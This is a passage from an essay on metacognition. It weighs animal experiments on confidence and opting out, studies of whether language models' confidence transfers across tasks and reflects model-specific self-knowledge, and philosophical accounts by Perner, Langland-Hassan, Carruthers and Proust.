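People can also compare their confidence across tasks. Mazancieux and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants made one visual and one auditory decision, then said which was more likely to be right. Their comparisons were as precise as when both decisions used the same sense. If visual and auditory confidence had different formats, converting one into the other would probably have made the comparisons less precise. But Mazancieux and colleagues found no comparable evidence for perception and memory, the pair that matters most for the animal experiments.

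The task-specific signals also weaken the case for the constitutive reading. Morales and colleagues argue that a purely generic signal, like a single dashboard light for low oil, an open door or a flat tyre, would make it hard to switch between tasks or strategies according to how well each is likely to work. A defender can reply that self-evaluation begins with a general signal, which the brain then labels with the task. The data are equally consistent with the prefrontal cortex first working out confidence for the current task and then passing it on in a general form.

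### Disrupting confidence in monkeys

A case of metacognition without a general signal would show that generality is not necessary for metacognition. Yudian Cai and colleagues, in *Time-sensitive prefrontal involvement in associating confidence with task performance illustrates metacognitive introspection*, describe macaque metacognition as highly domain-specific, so their experiment is a candidate. In the perceptual task, a monkey chose between a sharper and a blurrier picture. In the memory task, it watched a four-second video and chose which of two frames had come first. It expressed confidence by how long it kept its hand on its choice, from about five to eleven seconds, while waiting for a possible drink.

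Cai and colleagues used transcranial magnetic stimulation on two of the monkeys. In this technique, a coil beside the head sends a magnetic pulse that briefly disturbs the brain tissue beneath it. They aimed at area 46d, in the upper part of the lateral prefrontal cortex. For comparison, they turned the coil 90 degrees, which kept the sound and vibration the same. The two monkeys completed 4,624 trials.

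The monkeys' waiting times indicated their confidence. The key measure, metacognitive efficiency, compares how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones with how well an ideal observer with the same task ability could separate them. A pulse 100 milliseconds after the pictures appeared lowered this efficiency in both monkeys (p = .002 and p = .013), while a pulse 100 milliseconds after the choice had no detectable effect. Neither pulse changed how accurately or quickly the monkeys chose, or how long they waited on average.

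The monkeys' waiting times normally did not correlate with how quickly they had answered. After the early pulse, they waited less after slow answers (r = −0.195). Cai and colleagues suggest that the monkeys fell back on their own slowness as a cue when the pulse disrupted their usual cue. This is good evidence that the usual cue was not slowness.

Cai and colleagues used the pulse only in the perceptual task, so their result doesn't show that the signal was specific to perception. If the pulse had also disturbed the monkeys' confidence in their memories, that would have pointed to a shared signal. They suggest that area 46d may have a general role, since other studies have linked activity near it to confidence in memory.

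Their claim of domain specificity relies largely on the lack of correlation between efficiency in the two tasks (r = 0.11, p = .32). This figure comes from 80 pairs of daily scores, 20 from each of four monkeys. Each monkey finished all its sessions on one task before starting the other, so the memory and perceptual scores in each pair came from days weeks apart, and there is little reason to expect good days on one task to be paired with good days on the other. Accuracy did correlate between the tasks (r = 0.27, p = .015), so the comparison can detect a relationship, but accuracy is also much easier to measure in a single session than efficiency.

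Poor measurement can hide a strong relation. If two abilities have a true correlation of r, the correlation a researcher should expect to observe is

r_observed = r_true × √(reliability₁ × reliability₂)

where reliability is the share of the variation in each score that reflects real differences and not noise. With a true correlation of 0.5 and reliabilities of 0.3, the observed correlation would be only 0.15. Mazancieux and colleagues note that measures of metacognitive efficiency do have low reliability.

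Even a true correlation of zero would not show that there are two signals. A weather service might give the chances of rain and fog in the same format, as percentages, but predict rain well and fog badly. Likewise, a brain could express confidence about perception and memory in the same format but have much better information about one than the other. This may be true of the participants in the study by Morales and colleagues, whose efficiency scores for perception and memory did not correlate (r = −0.076), even though a decoder trained on one task carried over to the other. With only 24 people, though, the true correlation could lie anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.3.

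A correlation between tasks doesn't establish a general system either. Mazancieux and colleagues report that several larger studies found positive correlations between efficiency in memory and in perception, but they consider this relatively weak evidence. The scores could correlate because some people are more confident than others in everything they do, which in theory shouldn't affect measures of efficiency but in practice does.

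Selective damage is better evidence that metacognition has separate parts. In studies that Mazancieux and colleagues review, people with damage to the anterior prefrontal cortex had poorer metacognitive efficiency for perception but not for memory, while magnetic stimulation of the precuneus altered it for memory but not for vision. Morales and colleagues' decoder also transferred between tasks most reliably in the precuneus. An area can apparently hold a pattern common to two tasks when only one of them depends on that area, so finding a common format there does not show that the format guides confidence in both.

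The macaque experiment therefore isn't a clear case of metacognition without a general signal, but it does show what one would look like. If the pulse had spared confidence in memory, the monkeys would have had a private signal that tracked only their success in perception and could fail while perception itself was intact.

### Confidence in perception and reminders for memory

A general signal should also be useful for more than one kind of decision. Sachdeva and Gilbert (2024), in *Intention offloading*, tested whether people's confidence in perception predicts how often they set themselves reminders in a memory task. They extended a 2015 experiment by Gilbert, in which people with lower perceptual confidence set slightly more reminders.

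The 138 participants did two perceptual tasks, either before or after the memory task. They judged which of two grids had more filled squares or stronger contrast, and rated their confidence after each answer. The program adjusted the difficulty continually to keep everyone at about 70% correct, so that differences in confidence would not simply reflect differences in perceptual skill.

In the memory task, participants dragged 25 numbered circles off the screen in order and had to remember to take ten of them to particular sides. They could set a reminder by moving a circle next to its side in advance. Each circle they remembered unaided earned ten points, while each one with a reminder earned between one and nine, depending on the trial. Participants remembered 62% of the circles unaided and 99% with reminders, so on average they should have switched to reminders when these were worth more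 than about 6.3 points. They switched at 3.9, so they used reminders more often than was best for their scores.

People with more perceptual confidence switched to reminders only at a higher payment (r = .30), and so set fewer of them. But perceptual confidence did not reliably predict how far a person's switching point was from the best one (r = −.14, p = .057).

The difference between these two results matters because people with poor memories need more reminders. Someone who remembers 40% of the circles should switch at about four points, and someone who remembers 80% at about eight. If both do so, the first will set more reminders without being underconfident. Perceptual confidence correlated with actual performance in the memory task (r = .26), despite the adjustments to the difficulty of the perceptual tasks. People with low perceptual confidence may therefore have set more reminders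 mainly because their memories were worse. Sachdeva and Gilbert offer this explanation, and suggest that it can be rational for someone who does well at one task to expect to do well at another.

The correlation is also between people's averages, so it can't show that a signal of uncertainty on a particular trial guided both a confidence rating and a decision to set a reminder. A lasting belief about oneself, such as "I'm not very good at tests", could make someone cautious in both tasks without any monitoring of individual answers. Metacognitive efficiency, which measures how well confidence follows individual answers, predicted nothing in the memory task.

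The rat experiment by Masset and colleagues is a better test of flexible use, because the activity of the same neurons on a single trial predicted two different behaviours. In an equivalent experiment with people, researchers could give participants misleadingly poor feedback on some blocks of a perceptual task, then let them set reminders in a memory task. If the same person set more reminders after those blocks, memory ability could not explain the difference. Doing this trial by trial would show whether momentary confidence carries over, or only a person's general opinion of their abilities.

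## Transfer of confidence in language models

Researchers can change a language model's confidence more directly than a person's. They can train the model to express confidence better on one set of questions, then check whether it has also improved on others. The hard part is finding questions that are new to the model in a relevant sense.

### What counts as a new task

Brown knew which laboratory tasks her monkeys had practised because she had trained them. It is harder to find a task that is new to a large language model. The model first learns to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text, including exam papers, textbooks, quizzes and people's remarks about which questions are hard, and few written tasks are entirely unlike anything in that text.

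It is more useful to call a task new if the model has not been trained to express confidence on it. The brightness task was new to Brown's monkeys in this sense, because they had practised it without the opt-out. Researchers can ensure this in their own training, but they usually can't tell whether the company that built the model had already trained it to hedge on similar questions.

Even when a task meets this standard, success on it is weaker evidence of metacognition in a language model than in an animal. A monkey's rule about lines doesn't cover grey squares, but a language model may have learned such rules for almost every subject. It could have learned from text that questions about minor award winners are harder than questions about capital cities, or that long calculations go wrong more often than short ones. These associations are still stimulus-bound, but they cover the new task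 as well as the old one.

In the earlier calculation for a monkey, a stimulus-bound association had a 5% chance of producing immediate transfer, and successful transfer raised the probability of a private general signal from 0.30 to 0.51. If broad training raises that chance to 60% and the other figures stay the same, successful transfer raises the probability of a private general signal only to 0.24/0.69, or 0.35, and a stimulus-bound association is equally likely.

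Language models also learn from text how people talk about being unsure. Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, argues that models are badly suited to giving trustworthy self-reports, because they can produce a convincing one by imitating those in their training data. He prefers tests in which the model has to act on its confidence by responding in an unfamiliar way.

### Training a model to rate its answers

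Kadavath and colleagues ran an early test of transfer in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). They trained models to predict, before proposing an answer to a question, whether they would know it. This ability partly transferred to new kinds of question, although the predicted probabilities matched actual success less well there. Research has grown since then, but a survey, *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026), finds little consensus on how to define or assess metacognition in these systems.

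In *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025) tested several kinds of transfer in OpenAI's small GPT-4.1-mini and Meta's openly available Llama-3.1-70B. Both models were overconfident at first, and their confidence ratings clustered around values such as 0.85, 0.90 and 0.95.

The researchers fine-tuned the models, training them further on a smaller set of examples. Each example contained a question, an answer and a target confidence. To set the target, they sampled ten answers from the model and counted how many matched the most common one. The target was how often the model was right on questions with that much agreement, plus a little random noise. On expert multiple-choice questions, agreement of eight in ten might give a target of only 0.35, because a model can repeat the same mistake.

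Each training example used the model's own most common answer, whether or not it was right, so the model could learn little about the subjects from the training. This matters because better answers can also change AUC.

The training questions came from MMLU-PRO (expert knowledge), GSM8K (school mathematics) and TriviaQA (trivia). After training, GPT-4.1-mini was better at distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones on unseen questions from the same sets, with AUC rising by 0.17 (95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.20). Its accuracy rose by only one percentage point, which was not statistically significant.

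Steyvers and colleagues then tested the models on common misconceptions, medical cases and legal reasoning. The table gives the AUC of GPT-4.1-mini's ratings in these new domains. It also includes two other versions of the model, one trained to compare its confidence in two questions and one trained on both tasks.

| New domain | Before training | Trained to rate | Trained to compare | Trained on both |
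|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.76 |
| Medicine (MetaMedQA) | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| Law (LegalBench) | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.66 |

Training on ratings raised AUC by an average of 0.05 in the new domains (95% confidence interval 0.02 to 0.07). Calibration improved slightly overall but got worse for misconceptions, where the average gap between stated confidence and actual success grew from 0.10 to 0.18.

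The contrast between 0.17 and 0.05 probably exaggerates how much the model lost by changing domain. It started almost at chance on MMLU-PRO and GSM8K, with AUCs of 0.52 and 0.53, which left a lot of room to improve. On TriviaQA, where it started at 0.75, training on trivia raised its AUC by 0.08, which is not far from the gains in new domains. But the starting point doesn't fully explain the contrast, since the model began at only 0.58 on legal questions and still gained just 0.05, reaching 0.63. Steyvers and colleagues set aside 600 legal questions for training but did not use them. Fine-tuning a model on those questions would show how much higher its legal AUC could have been.

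The new domains also partly overlapped with the training data. MMLU-PRO includes questions on health and law, so the model had already practised rating its answers in both subjects. Questions about common misconceptions are a better test in one respect, because they often don't look difficult.

### From rating one answer to comparing two questions

In the comparison task, the model received two questions and predicted which one it was more likely to answer correctly. If the same signal guided these comparisons and the model's ratings of its answers, training on either task might also have improved performance on the other.

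Steyvers and colleagues found no reliable transfer in either direction between the rating and comparison tasks. For GPT-4.1-mini, comparison training changed the AUC of ratings in new domains by −0.02, with a confidence interval from −0.04 to 0.01. The interval excludes a gain even half as large as the one from rating training. Rating training did not help the model pick the question it would answer correctly (a change of 0.00, with an interval from −0.02 to 0.03).

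These tests changed the domain and the response at the same time. The change of domain can't be the whole explanation, because comparison training improved comparisons by 0.05 in the same three domains.

Steyvers and colleagues conclude that the models learned rating and comparing as separate routines rather than as two ways of expressing one signal. That may be right, but their experiment tested whether improvement on one task carries over to the other, not whether both tasks use the same signal. Someone who practises estimating distances in metres may not get better at saying which of two trees is farther away, even if she relies on the same view of the trees for both. Fine-tuning may likewise have changed how the models turned an internal signal into a number without changing the signal.

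*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes a hypothesis that could also explain the result. On this hypothesis, a model works out its confidence only when someone asks for it, not while it answers, so different requests could set off different computations.

Training on both rating and comparison raised GPT-4.1-mini's AUC for ratings in new domains by 0.03 more than rating training alone, and its comparisons agreed better with how consistently it answered the questions. Llama's ratings also improved by 0.03, but its comparisons were worse than after comparison training alone (0.66 against 0.69 on the consistency measure). Training a model on both tasks does not show that it can use its confidence in a third. Steyvers and colleagues suggest abstention, error detection and revising answers as further tests.

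Training on varied subject matter also helped. When the models learned to compare questions from only one of the three training sets, they improved little on the other two and sometimes got worse. As with Brown's monkeys, it is unclear whether variety creates a general signal or makes an existing one easier to use.

This kind of training does not always work. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports a negative result from a pre-registered test on Gemma 3 4B, a much smaller model from Google, although an unplanned later variation succeeded.

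In a further experiment, Steyvers and colleagues left out the step that converts agreement into accuracy, and AUC stayed about the same. The model could therefore learn which answers to trust from the agreement among its own answers, without any information about which were right. But a model probably also gives consistent answers to questions that are easy for most models, so it could have matched its targets by learning how hard questions are in general. Training GPT-4.1-mini on targets from Llama's answers could test this. If it gained as much as it did from its own targets, those targets would have taught it nothing specific to itself.

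### Removing the difficulty that models share

*When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (2026) draws on item response theory, a method from educational testing that separates a test-taker's ability from a question's difficulty. In the simplest version, the chance of a right answer is

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b)))

where θ is ability and b is difficulty. A model with an ability of 1 has a 73% chance on a question of difficulty 0 and a 27% chance on one of difficulty 2. If this formula were the whole truth, a model could judge its chances perfectly by knowing how hard each question was for everyone, plus a single number about itself.

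*LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (Moran and Whiting, 2026) tested whether models know anything more specific. The study covered 20 models, from Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but not the newest ones. Each model had to say, yes or no, whether it could answer individual questions from six benchmarks.

The main control compares two models on the same question, so the question's general difficulty can't explain why one model is more confident than the other. The table uses invented numbers to show a possible result on 20 questions that model A says it can answer and model B says it can't. The two models are equally accurate overall.

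| What confidence follows | Only A is right | Only B is right | Both or neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only shared difficulty | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Also each model's own strengths | 9 | 1 | 10 |

In the first row, the disagreement between the models doesn't predict which will do better, even though each model's confidence may predict its success well across all the questions. In the second row, each model's confidence partly reflects its own strengths.

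Moran and Whiting measured the relation between differences in confidence and differences in success with Kendall's τ, a correlation that runs from −1 to 1. For judgements made before attempting the questions, τ averaged 0.037 on general-knowledge questions, and 0.025 and 0.072 on two sets of maths problems.

Even these small values don't all reflect self-knowledge. If A is the stronger model and answers yes more often, it will tend to be right where the two disagree, without having any information about the particular questions. When Moran and Whiting compared only models with similar accuracy, the relation disappeared on every benchmark except one of the maths sets.

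Reasoning models, which write out steps before they reply, were the exception. When asked whether they could solve a problem, they often solved it and then reported how it had gone. The relation was clearest between a reasoning model and another kind of model (median τ of 0.129), and was not statistically significant between two models of the same kind. Moran and Whiting don't count this as the kind of metacognition they were looking for, which they define as judging one's abilities without exercising them. Their definition is narrower than the one most animal researchers use. It excludes a student who tries a problem before deciding to skip it, even though she is judging her own performance.

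In another check, they scrambled the questions separately for each model but kept each confidence judgement paired with its outcome. Each model's confidence still predicted its own success equally well, but the models no longer found the same questions hard. Outside that maths set, τ was higher in the scrambled data than in the real data. One would expect this if the models' confidence mostly follows difficulty that they share.

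The models' shared sense of difficulty also only roughly matched how hard the questions were for them. On general knowledge, the two correlated at 0.59, but the correlation fell to 0.23 when Moran and Whiting kept only the questions on which models differed substantially in both confidence and success.

They also found that the average judgement of all the models predicted a model's success better than that model's own judgements in six of seven comparisons. For instance, the average predicted Claude 3 Haiku's success on general knowledge with an AUC of 0.75, against 0.62 for 20 judgements by Claude 3 Haiku itself. However, averaging over many models removes random error, so a model with some knowledge of its own strengths could still predict its success less accurately than the average does.

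The yes-or-no format may also hide some self-knowledge, because a model that is 95% confident and one that is 55% confident would both say yes and be counted as agreeing. Success itself also varied mostly along one dimension, so a model's overall ability and a question's difficulty determine much of the model's chance of success. Even a model with perfect knowledge of its own strengths would then base its confidence largely on difficulty that models share.

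*Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) finds that much more remains after controlling for difficulty. It groups questions by how many of three other models solved them and compares right and wrong attempts only within each group. Across nine benchmarks and four models, stated confidence still separated right attempts from wrong ones with an average AUC of 0.74. Some of this separation probably comes from difficulty that the control missed, because questions in the same group can still differ a lot in difficulty. But graded confidence carries more information than a yes or no, which could explain part of the gap between the two papers. A model's confidence probably contains some information about that particular model, but less than its AUC suggests.

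The same paper used a record of the model's earlier attempts to raise the AUC to 0.79, above that of stated confidence. Another model's record didn't provide the same information. A record of a model's attempts is a public cue, because an observer could keep it too, but it is specific to that model. Conversely, a private signal inside a model may reflect only how hard a question is for everyone.

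In a cleaner experiment, researchers would control which questions are hard for which model. They could train two copies of one model on different sets of invented facts. A question that was easy for one copy would then be impossible for the other, and neither its wording nor any earlier text would reveal which copy could answer it. If each copy were confident only about its own facts, difficulty shared by both copies could not explain the result, although the familiarity of the invented names might.

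### Confidence that works better in some subjects

Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, measured how informative confidence is in different subjects. He gave trivia questions to four small models and took the average log-probability of the words, or parts of words, in each answer as the model's confidence. He then calculated

efficiency = I(correct; confidence) / H(correct)

H is the uncertainty about whether an answer is right, and I is how much of that uncertainty the confidence value removes. An efficiency of 0.2 means the confidence value removes a fifth of the uncertainty.

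All four models had their lowest efficiency in science and technology, with values from 0.08 to 0.26. Three had their highest in popular culture and one in sport. The differences within a model could be large, as with Gemma 2, which ranged from 0.08 to 0.28. Cacioli had also reported earlier that less accurate models had more informative confidence, but withdrew this claim after finding that his automatic scoring had marked many long but correct answers as wrong.

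Cacioli calculated confidence the same way for every question, so these differences arose within a common format, as with the weather service that predicts rain better than fog.

*The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (2026) finds a similar weakness in confidence that models state in words. Across 33 leading models, stated confidence separated right from wrong answers best in applied professional subjects and worst in formal reasoning and natural science. The profiles of individual models were too unreliable to interpret.

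These differences make poor transfer ambiguous. A model that learned to express confidence on popular culture might do worse on science because it has no general signal, or because its general signal is less informative about science.

### Answering, delegating and abstaining

Experimenters can tell a language model what a new response does, without the training an animal needs. This makes it easier to test whether confidence transfers to a new response, but a model may understand the instructions and still not use its confidence.

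*CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found many such failures among 54 openly available models, some of them very small. In one task, the models classified strings of letters and placed a high or low wager on each choice. Thirty-seven always placed the same wager, including some that classified the strings accurately. In a separate task with general-knowledge questions, the models' stated confidence had an average AUC of 0.57, against 0.71 for people. The probabilities that the models assigned to their answers did about as well as people's ratings, so they contained useful information that the stated confidence did not convey.

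Ackerman had models play a game with a teammate. The model could answer each question or delegate it to the teammate, and its goal was for the team to get as many right as possible. Before the game, the model saw how the teammate had done on similar questions. Ackerman had also tested each model on the questions without a teammate, so he could check whether it delegated the ones it had got wrong.

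A model could also delegate whenever a question looked hard, so Ackerman controlled for features such as a question's length, subject and difficulty as rated by people. For models that reveal their probabilities, he also controlled for the model's own estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer. With these controls, the correlation between having been right earlier and choosing to answer did not exceed 0.3 in any of 17 models. When he used the model's earlier uncertainty instead of its correctness, the correlation reached nearly 0.5 for the best model. He found no significant difference between factual and reasoning questions.

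The models often relied on surface features instead. For example, several delegated more of the questions with numerical answers, although they had done better than average on those. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised its team's score above what the better player would have achieved alone, by 5.4 and 8.6 percentage points on two sets of questions.

Response competition doesn't fully explain these results, because models could still succeed when they only had to say whether they would answer or delegate. But people's ratings and surface features may not capture everything that makes a question hard for language models. Controlling for other models' success rates as well would be a stronger test of whether each model was using information about itself.

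In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o 1,000 multiple-choice questions that it had to answer, and used its answer probabilities to measure its confidence. They then repeated the questions with an option to abstain, and it abstained on 57% of them. Its accuracy on the questions it chose to answer was 69%, compared with 64% on the full set when it had to answer every question.

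GPT-4o's earlier confidence predicted when it would abstain, with an effect about ten times larger than that of question difficulty. But difficulty was measured by GPT-4o's own success rate over 20 further attempts, with the answer options rearranged each time. This measure doesn't separate questions that are hard for all models from those that are hard for GPT-4o in particular. GPT-4o's confidence may therefore mostly reflect difficulty shared across models, even if it closely predicts abstention.

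Kumaran and colleagues also told the models to abstain whenever their confidence fell below a stated threshold, which they varied from 0% to 100%. GPT-4o abstained more as the threshold rose, and its earlier confidence still predicted its choices. But it was very cautious. When its confidence was 80%, it was as likely to abstain as to answer at a threshold of only about 46%. The same instructions had little effect on Gemma 3 27B until the experimenters tried 20 paraphrases and chose the one that worked best. How much a model uses its confidence to guide a new response can evidently depend a great deal on the wording of the instructions.

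### Signals inside the model

To test whether confidence causes abstention, Kumaran and colleagues changed Gemma's activations, the numbers that its layers compute. They averaged the activations over 25 high-confidence trials, did the same for 25 low-confidence trials, and subtracted one average from the other. They then added this difference, or its negative, to the activations while Gemma worked on other questions. Gemma abstained on 66.5% of questions when pushed most strongly towards low confidence and on 7% when pushed most strongly towards high confidence.

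The pattern gave impressive control over the model's behaviour, but it may have reflected more than confidence. The experimenters chose the trials by how much more probable the best answer was than the abstain option, so the pattern could have included a direct push towards or away from abstaining. Their analysis attributes 67% of the effect to a shift in probability between abstaining and answering. A model that picks the most probable option will abstain less when probability shifts towards answering, whatever caused the shift.

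Researchers could avoid this problem by taking the pattern from trials with no abstain option. To test for transfer, they could then add the pattern while the model rated its answers or decided which maths problems to delegate. If the pattern shifted these judgements too, that would be causal evidence of a signal used across several tasks and types of response.

A less intrusive method is to train a probe, a simple program that predicts confidence from a model's activations, much as a decoder does from brain scans. A probe using activations from just before Gemma answered explained 58% of the variation in confidence measured from Gemma's answer probabilities, and 39% of the variation in the confidence it stated when later asked to rate that answer. A probe using activations from the end of the question, before the answer options appeared, explained almost none of the variation in either measure.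 This is evidence against the idea that Gemma's confidence depended only on the topic or wording of the question, though the options also affect how hard a question is.

Across the four models that Kumaran and colleagues analysed, the two measures of confidence correlated at only about 0.3 to 0.4, and each predicted abstention even when the other was taken into account. More than one signal may therefore guide the decision to abstain.

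Kumaran and colleagues trained and tested their probes on questions from a single factual dataset, so their results show that Gemma's activations contain information about confidence, but not that this information has the same format across tasks. To match the cross-task brain experiments, one would train a probe on factual questions and test it on mathematics without adjusting it.

The result would depend on what the probe is trained to predict. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* cites a finding by Miao and Ungar that the signals for calibration and for stated confidence lie in perpendicular directions in a model's activations. If so, a probe trained to predict a model's stated confidence could transfer perfectly to a new task and still reveal little about whether the model's answers there were right.

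## Whether a general confidence signal is about the self

If a probe trained on factual questions also worked on mathematics, that would show that a language model carries the same signal in both subjects, but not what the signal is about. A high value might mean that the model is likely to be right, or only that the question is easy, and either meaning would carry over from one subject to the other. An animal that opts out sensibly on a new task raises the same question, because its signal is self-directed only if it is about the animal's own state or ability rather than the task.

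### Judging that a trial is difficult

The psychologist Josef Perner raised this problem in a 2012 book chapter, which the philosopher Peter Langland-Hassan discusses at length in *Unwitting Self-Awareness?* An animal that uses the opt-out well may simply have judged the trial to be difficult. Memory tests and brightness tests can both be difficult, so an animal that had learned to opt out of difficult trials would do so immediately in a new task. But it would be judging the trial, which it could do without being aware of itself.

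One reply is that difficulty depends on the subject, since a monkey with sharper eyes would find fewer trials difficult. Perner answers that many judgements about the world also depend on the subject. Whether a room seems hot depends partly on the state of one's body, and whether someone seems attractive depends on one's tastes. Yet the judgement "this room is hot" is about the room, and nobody would call it metacognition.

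The comparison with attractiveness is better than the one with heat. A room has a temperature whoever is in it, but a trial can be difficult only for someone, just as a face can be attractive only to someone. A person who finds a face attractive is still thinking about the face.

Perner (2011), in *Metacognition of Ignorance*, had already made a similar point about fear. A person who freezes at the sight of a snake may do so because she is afraid or because the snake is frightening. The two occur together, so her freezing doesn't show that she has noticed her own fear. He also asked whether an animal needs to judge anything at all. Being ignorant might be enough to make it opt out, without it thinking that it is ignorant.

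Perner and Dienes, in *How to Assess Metacognition in Infants and Animals?*, illustrate this with a meeting. People predicting whether a colleague will attend have to consider whether the colleague knows about the meeting. To predict their own attendance, they only have to know about it, and knowing that they know would add nothing. Perner and Dienes think the same may be true of chimpanzees and toddlers who peek into tubes when they haven't seen which one contains the bait. Their ignorance leads them to look, and it is unclear what they would gain from also knowing that they are ignorant.

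Changing the task can't rule out either explanation, because both difficulty and ignorance can occur in any task.

### From a difficult question to one's own ignorance

Langland-Hassan accepts that the animal tasks may require only a judgement of difficulty, but argues that this judgement can be the first step towards knowing one's own mind. He builds on the philosopher Gareth Evans's idea that a person can find out whether she believes it is raining without looking inward. She can consider whether it is raining and, if she concludes that it is, infer that she believes it. Alex Byrne, another philosopher, turned this into a rule: if p, believe that you believe that p.

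The rule doesn't explain how people know that they have no opinion. Someone in London may have no idea whether it is raining in San Francisco, and she couldn't learn this about herself from any fact about the weather there. But she may find the question difficult. Langland-Hassan therefore proposes a second rule, which is to believe that one doesn't know the answer if the question is very difficult. An animal that detects difficulty could take the first step of this rule, even if it lacked the concept of knowledge needed for the second step.

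The original criterion was supposed to identify metacognition, but on Langland-Hassan's account a monkey that passes may have only one component of metacognition. That component also doesn't have to be general, since a person who could judge difficulty only in arithmetic could still follow the rule there and learn that she didn't know the answer to a sum. Transfer would therefore show only how widely a subject could use the rule.

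The rule also fails if people judge a question's difficulty by how hard others find it. A quiz champion may know the capital of Burkina Faso and also know that few people can name it. If she applied the rule to difficulty for others, she would wrongly conclude that she didn't know the answer. Langland-Hassan therefore requires that people assess difficulty through their own engagement with the question, not by a more objective standard. A transfer test doesn't check which standard they use, since questions that are difficult for most people are usually difficult for the subject as well. His reply therefore seems to replace the criterion instead of defending it.

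It is also debatable how far a first step towards metacognition should itself count as metacognitive. The first step in following Byrne's rule may be to look out of the window, which isn't metacognition. Langland-Hassan answers that judgements of difficulty are special because they are closely tied to our conception of ourselves as thinkers who can be wrong. That is plausible for people, who have such a conception, but it is less clear why detecting difficulty should be closer to metacognition than detecting rain for an animal without one.

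### Appraising risk

In Carruthers and Williams's risk-appraisal account, the animal doesn't need to judge difficulty because it imagines each available response and picks the one whose likely outcome feels best.

They cite capuchin monkeys in support. In early experiments with two possible answers, macaques used the opt-out well but capuchins did not, and some researchers concluded that capuchins lacked metacognition. Carruthers and a colleague suggested instead that capuchins were less sensitive to risk. A later experiment used six possible answers, which lowered the chance of a correct guess from 50% to about 17%, and the capuchins began to opt out adaptively. This result supports the risk explanation but doesn't exclude metacognition, because an animal that can tell when it is likely to be wrong also has more reason to opt out when a guess is less likely to be correct.

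Another argument for metacognition in monkeys is that people behave much like monkeys in these tasks and say they opted out because they felt unsure. Carruthers and Williams reply that people give these explanations afterwards and are often wrong about what caused their choices. A person may opt out because she is uncertain but notice her uncertainty only when someone asks.

Their standard for metacognition doesn't require an animal to have the concept of uncertainty. Someone who sees a bear as a shadowy shape in the forest and thinks "that might be dangerous" is thinking about the bear, even if she doesn't recognize it as one. An animal might likewise represent its own uncertainty without recognizing it as uncertainty. But it would still have to represent the uncertainty somehow, and in their view a bad feeling about the available answers doesn't do that.

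*Relationships between implicit and explicit uncertainty monitoring and mindreading* (Nicholson, Williams and colleagues, 2019), which found almost no correlation between opting out and explicit confidence judgements, also tested this account. Its autistic and non-autistic participants took tests of mindreading, the ability to work out what other people think and feel. Mindreading correlated with the accuracy of confidence judgements in both groups, but not with performance on the opt-out task. This fits the view that people judge their confidence by applying mindreading to themselves, while opting out requires only assessing the risk.

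Unreliable scores could hide a real correlation, but a later set of experiments is less open to this objection. *Linking Metacognition and Mindreading* (Nicholson, Williams and colleagues, 2021) used a betting task like the one Kornell and colleagues gave monkeys. Non-autistic adults either bet on their answers or rated their confidence, sometimes while doing a second task that required mindreading. The second task made their confidence ratings less accurate but had no significant effect on their bets. A further experiment used other second tasks to test whether any distraction would have the same effect.

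Nicholson and colleagues attribute the bets to fluency. When a person finds an answer easily, she feels good, and feeling good makes her more willing to take a risk. She doesn't have to notice that the answer came easily. Like other uses of fluency, this effect would transfer to new tasks.

These experiments are good evidence that people can bet sensibly without the resources they use to judge their confidence explicitly, but weaker evidence that betting involves no metacognition. Fleming distinguishes a person's private estimate of her chances from how she communicates it to others. The mindreading task may have disrupted only the communication, in which case the same private estimate could have guided both the ratings and the bets. Experimenters could test this by having people rate their confidence on a scale that only a computer would use, so that they had no reason to consider how another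 person would understand their ratings.

### Feelings about one's own thinking

The philosopher Joëlle Proust defends a kind of metacognition that requires no thoughts about thoughts. In what she calls procedural metacognition, a subject uses feelings, such as a feeling of knowing or of uncertainty, to monitor and control its cognitive activity. *How does metacognition work?* gives the example of trying to recall a name. The person can't inspect the name because she hasn't found it yet, but signs such as how quickly the search gets going and how coherent the activity is can indicate whether it is likely to succeed. The brain has learned from past searches which of these signs predict success, and it produces a feeling based on them.

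Proust (2019), in *From Comparative Studies to Interdisciplinary Research on Metacognition*, puts such feelings into words as "this is difficult" or "this looks correct", rather than "I am really good at that". Perner describes what the animal judges in similar terms. The disagreement is about whether a feeling that arises from and guides one's own mental activity is metacognitive even if it seems to be about the task.

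Proust cites an experiment in which monkeys collected tokens by classifying displays of dots. A monkey lost all its tokens if it made one error. After seeing each display, it could cash in its tokens before answering, although this led to an unpleasant delay. Monkeys cashed in often when they were uncertain, which Proust takes as evidence that they combined their uncertainty with what they stood to lose. She argues that a simple dislike of difficult displays can't explain this. That seems right, but the risk-appraisal account can explain it, because an animal that foresees a likely error would feel worse about it when it has more tokens to lose.

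Langland-Hassan raises a similar problem for Proust's model of the underlying mechanism. In this model, one process gathers evidence for the possible answers, while another uses past successes and failures to adjust how much evidence is needed to answer. Proust describes the second process as setting a level of confidence. But one could equally say that it learns which level of difficulty is worth attempting, in which case everything in the model is about the task.

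Another problem is that nearly all skilled behaviour would be metacognitive if monitoring and control were enough. Perner and Dienes mention a cat that gauges whether it can jump across a gap, and mountain goats that climb well almost from birth. Proust answers that metacognition applies to activities that aim at information, such as remembering or perceiving. The cat needs to know whether it can jump, not whether it knows enough about the gap. Proust adds that metacognition produces conscious feelings that the subject can use or ignore. These conditions would exclude the email filter without appealing to transfer, as long as the filter has no conscious feelings. But testing whether a monkey's feelings are conscious is much harder than testing whether its opt-outs transfer.

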